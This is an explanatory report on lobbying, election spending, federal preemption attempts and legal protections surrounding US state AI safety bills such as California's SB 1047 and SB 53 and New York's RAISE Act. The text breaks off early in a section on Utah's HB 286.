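# Legal and political pressure against state AI safety bills, and the protections for those who write them

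## What are state AI safety bills, and who writes them?

A state AI safety bill is a proposed law in a US state that would place safety, transparency or risk duties on those who build or deploy artificial intelligence systems. The most disputed bills concern "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose systems, which only a few companies can afford to train. States acted because Congress had not. In September 2026 senators were still negotiating a national safety bill, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Opponents of the state bills include technology companies, trade associations and federal officials. They have used lobbying, election spending, federal threats and lawsuits, and one company has sent legal demands for documents to people who helped write a bill. Supporters have also lobbied and spent money.

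### What the main measures require

California's Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, went furthest. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. From 2026, the developer would also have needed to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state Attorney General could have sued to enforce it.

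Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings, so it could burden harmless uses and miss a small, specialized model that was just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics to study what the state should do instead.

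Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, drew on that group's report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a bill tracker's copy of the enacted text, sets two tiers of requirements. The first applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.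 The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework and follow it. Unlike SB 1047, it does not forbid anyone to release a model. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, presented the requirement as making leading companies' existing voluntary promises legally binding.

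Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it, which brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended act requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version.

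Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same 72-hour deadline and fines, according to an NBC 5 Chicago report on the website of Encode, an advocacy group. It is the first state law to require third-party audits of AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in May 2024, addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described it as widely considered the first comprehensive AI legislation in the country. It required companies that build or use "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent those systems from discriminating unlawfully. High-risk systems were those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Companies that used one also had to assess its effects and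 tell people when it helped decide their case. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and has since replaced it.

California added two auditing laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, expressly does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit, although some press accounts imply that these bodies will now check every new frontier model. AB 1405 regulates the auditors and calls for a public registry of them by January 1, 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, no unregistered person may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law.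 An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

Even these mild laws had opponents. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would create a California-only regime while national and international standards were still taking shape. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Industry was also divided over SB 53, which Anthropic backed and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed.

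### How a bill gets written

Only a legislator can introduce a bill, but the idea and often the first draft come from someone else. In California, a bill's official "sponsor" can be an outside group, which brings the proposal to a legislator, suggests wording, gathers support and sends witnesses to hearings. (In New York and in Congress, "sponsor" usually means a legislator.) The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three such groups as the bill's "source": Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project and Encode. According to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener introduced speakers from Encode and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors at a committee hearing. An event notice on Encode's site describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as "a central figure behind" SB 53. These public records don't show who wrote each clause, so finding out would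 require the drafts and emails.

The legislator who takes up the proposal becomes the bill author. The legislator's aides work through the wording with the sponsor and decide what to keep. They then send the proposal to the legislature's lawyers, who in California work in the Office of Legislative Counsel. These lawyers serve members of both parties. They put the proposal into statutory form and write the neutral digest that opens every California bill.

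After the author introduces the bill, it goes to one or more committees. Committee staff answer to the committee and its chair, not to the bill author. They analyze the text, record who supports and opposes it, and often negotiate amendments that the chair wants before a vote. Outsiders can easily see their role. For example, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) ends with the name and phone number of the Judiciary Committee staff member who prepared it.

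Amendments can change a bill substantially. When the Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency rules in July. The September amendments, as listed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made companies' assessments of the models they use internally confidential. By then the governor's office was also involved. Encode said that it had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. In the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the administration for helping to refine the bill.

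SB 813, sponsored by another outside group, Fathom, changed even more. The first version in CalMatters' *SB 813* would have had the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later hurt someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Amendments removed that presumption first. They also added a new state safety commission and later removed it. In the law that Newsom signed, an audit is only one piece of evidence that a court may consider. A file of old drafts from such a bill would consist mostly of text that never became law, and it would show who asked for the legal protection, who resisted it and what each side gave up.

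"Drafter" is therefore a loose word. Leaving aside the governor's aides, who belong to the executive branch, it covers three groups whose legal positions differ:

- **Legislators**, who hold elected office and whose work on bills has the oldest and strongest protection.
- **Legislative staff**, meaning personal aides, committee staff and the legislature's lawyers. The legislature employs them, and their protection derives mostly from that of the members they serve.
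- **Outside drafters**, such as Encode or Fathom. They are private citizens and organizations, and helping to write a bill does not give them a legislator's status. They rely mainly on the First Amendment and on the limits that court rules place on any demand for documents.

An advocate might email a marked-up draft to a senator's aide, who forwards it to Legislative Counsel. All three would then have a copy of the email, and they could have quite different rights to refuse to hand it over.

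### Four legal terms

**Discovery** is the stage of a lawsuit, normally before trial, in which each side can demand documents and testimony. The demands must be relevant to the claims or defenses and, in federal court, proportionate to the needs of the case. Within those limits they can be broad, and they commonly include private emails.

A **subpoena** is a legal order to produce documents or testify. It is the usual way to get evidence from a non-party, someone who is neither suing nor being sued. In most civil cases, a lawyer for one side can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, so receiving one does not mean a court has found the demand reasonable. A person who ignores it can still be penalized for contempt. A recipient who objects can refuse in writing or file a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel or narrow the demand. Calvin received a subpoena from OpenAI at his home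 in 2025. Government agencies and legislative committees can also issue subpoenas, under their own rules.

A **privilege** is a right to withhold evidence that a court could otherwise compel, such as confidential talks between lawyer and client. It can apply even to plainly relevant evidence, because the law treats the protected relationship or activity as more important than the evidence. An immunity, by contrast, protects a person from being sued or held liable. A legislator who cannot be sued over a bill may still receive a demand for emails about it in a lawsuit between other people.

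**Preemption** occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. States can preempt city laws in the same ways. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if they were adopted on or after January 1, 2025, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

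### Who applies pressure, and when

The methods differ in who can use them and when. Lobbyists mostly try to influence the text of a bill, while opponents who want to sue normally have to wait until it becomes law.

| Pressure | Who uses it | Stage of the bill's life |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Companies and trade associations; advocacy groups on the other side | From the first draft to the governor's decision, and again when anyone proposes to amend the law |
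| Election money | Super PACs, committees that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates; both sides have them | The bill author's next campaign, often after the bill has passed |
| Federal threats | The White House, federal agencies and members of Congress | During debate in the state legislature and after enactment |
| Lawsuits against the law | Companies, trade associations and sometimes the federal government | After the governor signs, often before the law takes effect |
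| Subpoenas | Parties to a lawsuit, which may concern something other than the bill | Any stage, because the timing follows the lawsuit |

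## How do lobbying and election money work against these bills and their authors?

Lobbying is the attempt to persuade officials to pass, change or stop a measure, and in a state capitol most of it is routine. A company's lobbyist meets the bill author's aides, sends them replacement wording, testifies at hearings and writes to committee chairs. The lobbyist can usually offer to drop the company's opposition in exchange for an amendment. Once both chambers have passed a bill, lobbyists turn to the governor, who can still veto it. Some companies also campaign in public, with op-eds and open letters, to make a vote for the bill look risky.

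Companies that lobby in California report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to say what they asked for. The best evidence of that is often their letters, when someone makes them public.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 in 2024 included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wanted the federal government to set the rules. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in the US House, also opposed the bill. Anthropic instead asked for amendments, got several, and then sent Newsom a letter that *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) described as tentative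 support.

Much of the public fight was over what the bill would do. Some opponents told startup founders that they could go to prison if somebody misused their model. The claim had a basis in earlier drafts, which made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A prosecutor could have charged someone who knowingly lied in the certificate, but no version made it a crime to fail to foresee misuse. Wiener said so publicly, and in August he removed the perjury provision.

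The dispute over open models was harder to settle by reading the bill. Companies such as Meta publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the models. Critics argued that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would amount to a ban on open release, because no developer can switch off copies on other people's machines. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, and he amended the bill to make that explicit.

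That answered the literal objection, but critics still had a reasonable point about incentives. A company that might be sued over what strangers later did with its model could decide not to publish it, though nobody could show in advance how many companies would. Startups had a similar worry, because many build products on models that larger companies publish. The duties would rarely have applied to startups directly, since few would ever spend $100 million on a training run.

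It is hard to tell how much the lobbying contributed to the veto. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, which differs from the complaints about prison and shutdowns. The lobbying's effect on the August amendments is easier to trace. They removed the perjury provision, dropped a planned state office for frontier models, and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The bill's main corporate opponents still opposed the amended version.

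### OpenAI's letter on SB 53

OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through the legislature. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, later described the letter as an attempt to gut the bill. He said OpenAI proposed "waiving all the requirements" for companies that help federal agencies evaluate models in any way. thezvi reproduced his account in *OpenAI #15*.

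The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Kwon pointed out that OpenAI was already one of the few companies taking part. If Calvin described the proposal correctly, it would therefore have exempted OpenAI. But taking part did not require a company to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state, both of which SB 53 would require.

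"We did not oppose SB53," OpenAI's Kwon wrote, adding that the company had offered comments to harmonize the bill with other standards. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said OpenAI had worked to improve the bill and preferred a single federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. In thezvi's view, the letter was plainly opposition, and in bad faith.

Both descriptions of the letter can be accurate. Kwon's statement holds if opposing a bill means asking officials to kill it. But Calvin was complaining that the amendment would leave little of the bill, and Kwon's reply didn't address that. A company that already submits to federal tests can fairly object to repeating similar work for each state, but an exemption from every requirement goes well beyond avoiding duplicate tests. Calvin wasn't neutral either, since his organization had sponsored the bill and OpenAI had subpoenaed him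 while it was pending.

SB 53 became law without a general exemption. It includes a much narrower version, which lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

### Why Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores

Election money usually arrives later than lobbying and targets the career of a bill's author rather than the bill's wording. Leading the Future, the largest AI political spending network, launched in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced its method to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Donors build a very large fund, spend it against candidates who favor regulation the donors dislike, and support friendly candidates in both parties.

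Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, also contributed. By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). Its Think Big arm focuses on Democratic races and its American Mission arm on Republican ones. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that the network's donors want light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

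Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, was running for Congress in the state's 12th district. The district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future had opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law, according to Newsday (2026). The group still called his views extreme and spent millions on ads against him.

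Hochul had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, six months before the primary, so defeating Bores could not stop it. His defeat was also unlikely to send an opponent of AI regulation to Washington, because his main rival, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act. The spending makes more sense as a message to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, described it that way to Rogelberg, saying that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input becomes a target.

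Super PAC ads don't have to mention the issue their donors care about. In a Texas House primary, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior." The ad didn't explicitly mention artificial intelligence, though it had a line about investing in technology to "defeat China," The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Viewers would have had little reason to connect it with a dispute over AI law. Gober won the nomination.

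### The money on the other side

Supporters of AI regulation outspent Leading the Future in Bores's race. Most of their money came through Public First, a network meant to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs it. Like Leading the Future, the network has a super PAC for each party. It also has a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

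Anthropic disclosed its own support, announcing a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026 and saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). Gage put its total gifts by November at $40 million. But Sledge reported that Anthropic prohibited spending its money on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network, and some of the company's researchers gave to the network's super PACs.

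It is therefore misleading to say that Anthropic paid for the Bores ads, although Public First does have ties to Anthropic. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since a nonprofit can use one donor's money for its other work and spend more of everyone else's on campaigns. Carson told Newsday that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. But Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups" it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Several of Bores's primary opponents made the same charge, and Jack Schlossberg called the contest a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

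Some of the pro-Bores money came from outside Public First. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million and said he was responding to "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates." He has his own super PAC, You Can Push Back. Another group, Dream NYC, raised money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

### How much each side spent on Bores

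Super PACs must report what they spend for or against a federal candidate to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), usually within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to an election. Journalists and independent trackers add up the filings. Arizona Capitol Times (2026), for example, relied on the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the two big networks separately. Published figures for this race range from $7.6 million to $27 million, mostly because they cover different things.

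| Published figure | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $7.6 million against Bores | Leading the Future, shortly before the primary | Newsday |
| More than $8.1 million against Bores | Leading the Future, after the primary | Stan |
| About $13 million for Bores | Public First only | NOTUS |
| About $15 million for Bores | Public First only | Stan |
| Nearly $19 million for Bores | Three AI-focused political committees | Arizona Capitol Times |
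| $21.3 million for and against | Leading the Future and Public First combined | Sledge |
| $27 million for and against | All the AI groups on both sides | Rogelberg |

Most of these figures agree when they cover the same groups. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million from the combined $21.3 million leaves about $13 million for Public First. The larger $19 million total for Bores adds allied committees, presumably Larsen's and Dream NYC. The $15 million figure for Public First alone is harder to explain, though it may reflect later filings or include an ally's spending.

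Those totals exclude the money spent promoting Lasher, who won. A super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him, NOTUS reported. Including Leading the Future's attacks on Bores, about $18 million was spent in ways that helped Lasher, compared with about $19 million for Bores. Anthropic's allies may have outspent OpenAI's by more than two to one, but Bores's overall advantage over Lasher was much smaller.

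### What the primary result shows

Lasher won on June 23, 2026 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg came a distant third. NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, which is true in the narrow sense that its target, Bores, lost.

There are good reasons to doubt that Leading the Future's ads decided the race. Observers had expected Lasher to win, according to Rogelberg. Lasher had Bloomberg's money and the support of Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring incumbent. Calvin argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of the seat. But Calvin's organization, Encode, agreed with Bores about regulation, so he had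 reason to read the result that way, and a candidate's polling normally rises during a campaign. *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (Moore, 2026) concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances. Some $27 million of AI money was spent across both sides of the race, and nobody can separate the effects.

The result also did little for the donors' policy aims. On election night Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take cues from either, and he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Carson had said beforehand that he would be comfortable with Lasher and that "we win either way." Kovacevich thought Public First had lost something too, because it wanted to claim that it had elected a well-known champion of AI regulation.

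### The national record after November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats across the whole 2026 cycle, according to the Tech Influence Watch figures in Stan. Gage used a different tracker, with data to November 6, and put the total at $72.3 million. Of that, Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million and groups wanting stronger regulation spent $44.4 million.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure because it combines the AI committees with the cryptocurrency industry's, which spent about $170 million by themselves. Its finding that the committees' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called is therefore better evidence about crypto than about AI.

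Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races for Congress, by Gage's count, and lost all of them. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Gage found $3.2 million in spending on that race in the federal filings and $4.8 million in press reports. Most of the network's general-election money went to safe seats. The Democrats that Public First backed won, while most of its Republicans lost.

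A committee's overall win rate is not a useful measure because it includes safe seats. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A committee can raise its win rate by writing small checks to candidates who are going to win, though those checks may still earn it some goodwill in Congress.

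Leading the Future's losses should also be interpreted cautiously, because its losing candidates in the competitive races were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave. The same is true of the pro-regulation side's wins. The donors seem to have been disappointed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future, which had just over $20 million left, said it would be back for 2028.

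### Scott Wiener's race for Congress

Wiener's race for Pelosi's San Francisco seat in the same election went quite differently from Bores's. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reported that he defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. Campaign filings show at least $18 million spent to support Wiener and $5 million to support Chan, according to Zhou and Gilman's *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (2026). Those totals cover all support, not only money from people interested in AI.

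Some of it did come from the AI fight. Zhou (2026) reported in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that Public First Action put another $3 million behind Wiener in October. If Anthropic's restriction on its gifts held, that money must have come from the nonprofit's other donors. Leading the Future doesn't appear to have seriously tried to stop him, since his race isn't on Gage's list of the competitive general-election races it entered. By then the network was already cautious about contested seats.

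Election money can help bill authors as well as threaten them. Wiener wrote the most demanding of the state AI safety bills and moved up to Congress with help from one of the AI networks. A legislator considering a similar bill in 2026 could reasonably expect money from one side and attacks from the other.

### The complaint about hidden payees

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a government ethics group, accused Leading the Future's two arms, American Mission and Think Big, of concealing whom they were paying. Its FEC complaint alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations. The payments totaled over $10 million in the first months of the year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both corporations registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centers as their official locations.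 Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing The Intercept's analysis, reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations by late October. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Federal law requires a committee to identify anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. If it pays an intermediary that hires the film crews, mail houses and consultants, the public filing may show only the intermediary. In a complaint, the Campaign Legal Center alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules, but it doesn't dispute the committees' right to spend the money.

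The complaint also concerns a different kind of secrecy from the one Vlasto attacked. Leading the Future's super PACs have to name their donors, and the complaint is about where the money went afterwards. With Public First Action, the public cannot see who most of the donors are. A bill author trying to find out who is behind a campaign may run into either problem.

### What the law allows

Almost everything in these campaigns is lawful because the First Amendment protects it. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on what people spend independently for or against a candidate, but let Congress keep limiting donations to candidates. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the same freedom to corporations. Two months later, a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that Congress could not cap donations to groups that only spend independently. Those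 decisions led to super PACs.

The main condition is that a super PAC must act independently of candidates. It may attack Bores every day for six months, but it may not plan the ads with Lasher's campaign. A donor who promises a legislator money in return for killing a bill, or threatens to spend against that legislator unless the bill dies, risks prosecution for bribery or extortion. But it is normally lawful for a group to announce publicly that it will oppose people who write bills like the RAISE Act, even if legislators understand the announcement as a warning.

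The right to petition the government protects lobbying, including some misleading campaigns. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken antitrust law by running a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. Courts will therefore usually not punish an exaggerated claim about what SB 1047 would do, and the bill's author has to answer it in public. If an ad makes false statements about the author personally, the author may be able to sue for defamation. But under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an elected official must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

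Legislative privilege, which lets legislators withhold some evidence about their work, doesn't protect them from lobbying or election spending. A super PAC can buy television ads without suing anyone or demanding documents, so the legislator has nothing to refuse. Running for office also isn't legislative work. In *United States v. Brewster* (1972), a bribery case against a senator, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection for legislators covers legislative acts but not the political activities that members of Congress also carry out.

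A targeted author can raise money, reply to the ads, or file a complaint if a group breaks the disclosure or coordination rules. Aides on the public payroll can explain what a bill says, but they can't work on the campaign during office hours. For most state legislators, the practical difficulty is finding enough money to respond. Bores had allies who could match an $8 million attack, and the national press was covering his race. An author in a little-noticed legislative primary may have nobody to pay for a reply, even when opponents spend a small fraction of that amount.

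## How has the federal government pressed states to drop AI laws?

Federal law can override a state AI law in two main ways: Congress can pass a statute, or an agency can issue a regulation under a power Congress gave it. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a statute. Over the previous year, the main attempts to override state laws were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House also pressured individual legislators, most openly in Utah.

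### The moratorium that failed in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget and tax bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred all states and cities for ten years from enforcing most of their laws on AI models and automated decisions. It set no federal safety rules to replace them.

The Senate was using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort there, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up a share of that money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

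That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. But many Republicans in the states did object. KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws* quoted Representative Doug Fiefia, who defended Utah's approach as thoughtful. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, later called the prospect of a ten-year lockout "genuinely scary" in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

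House Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a clause inside it can become law without winning a separate vote. Trump publicly supported the push a day after the first reports, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed preemption. The leaders left preemption out of the final text in December, and Trump turned to an executive order.

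### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he argued that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups, and that some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models. His only named example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The order instructs federal officials, and each instruction affects the states differently.

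| Who must act | What the order tells them to do | Effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | None unless a court rules against the law |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days | None directly, but a listed state may face a lawsuit or lose money |
| Commerce Department | Deny states on the list some of their federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows | The law stays in force and the state pays for keeping it |
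| All agencies | Consider attaching AI conditions to other discretionary grants | A state can refuse the grant and keep its law |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | A binding rule could override state law, if Congress has given the FCC that power |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs | None directly, because a policy statement is only the agency's view of the law |

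The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026 and later joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law.

The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion. The order targets "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for building networks, which totaled roughly $20 billion nationally. The Commerce Department's deadline for the list was March 11, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's late-November review of the year's federal moves doesn't mention a published list or any state that had lost money.

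The instruction on other grants could matter more to someone still writing a bill, because it lets agencies consider making a grant conditional on the state not enacting a conflicting law. A state that already has such a law could be asked to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. The Commerce list covers only existing laws, so California's and New York's frontier safety laws were likely to be among the first targets, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

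The order also contains exemptions for child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. These apply only to the legislation that Trump told his advisers to draft for Congress, which may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on those subjects. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the White House from opposing a bill with child safety provisions.

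### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution, a president's instructions to his own officials do not override state law the way a federal statute can. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to change the legal duties of people outside the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

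*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the AI dispute. To comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners. Texas refused because its own rules limited repeated challenges to a conviction. The Supreme Court held that the president could not set those rules aside on his own.

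Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made the same point about the AI order four days after Trump signed it. He wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." The order did not stop Governor Hochul from signing New York's RAISE Act about a week later, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1 as planned.

Under the order, the task force can still ask a federal court to block a state's law, and defending the law takes time and money even if the state wins. A state that keeps its law could also lose grant money, although it could challenge the grant conditions too. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed drinking under the age of 21, but it required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Congress wrote no AI condition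 into the broadband program, so a state could argue that the Commerce Department has no power to add one. The order's phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" leaves that question open.

Agencies face a similar limit. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The FCC regulates communications, and no statute clearly gives it authority over AI developers' safety reports.

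The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on its proposed policy statement. In the statement, the FTC argued that federal law would override a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A court could still find a real conflict between a state law and the Federal Trade Commission Act, but the finding would rest on the act, not the FTC's statement. The FTC's theory also fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act poorly, because neither requires a model to give untrue answers. The Justice Department would have a more relevant argument in the order's separate objection to state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

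### The letter against Utah's HB 286

Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in the Utah House in January 2026. The bill would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, protected employees who reported dangers, and imposed civil penalties on large developers that broke the rules. It resembled SB 53, which David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had criticized for adding to a patchwork of state rules.

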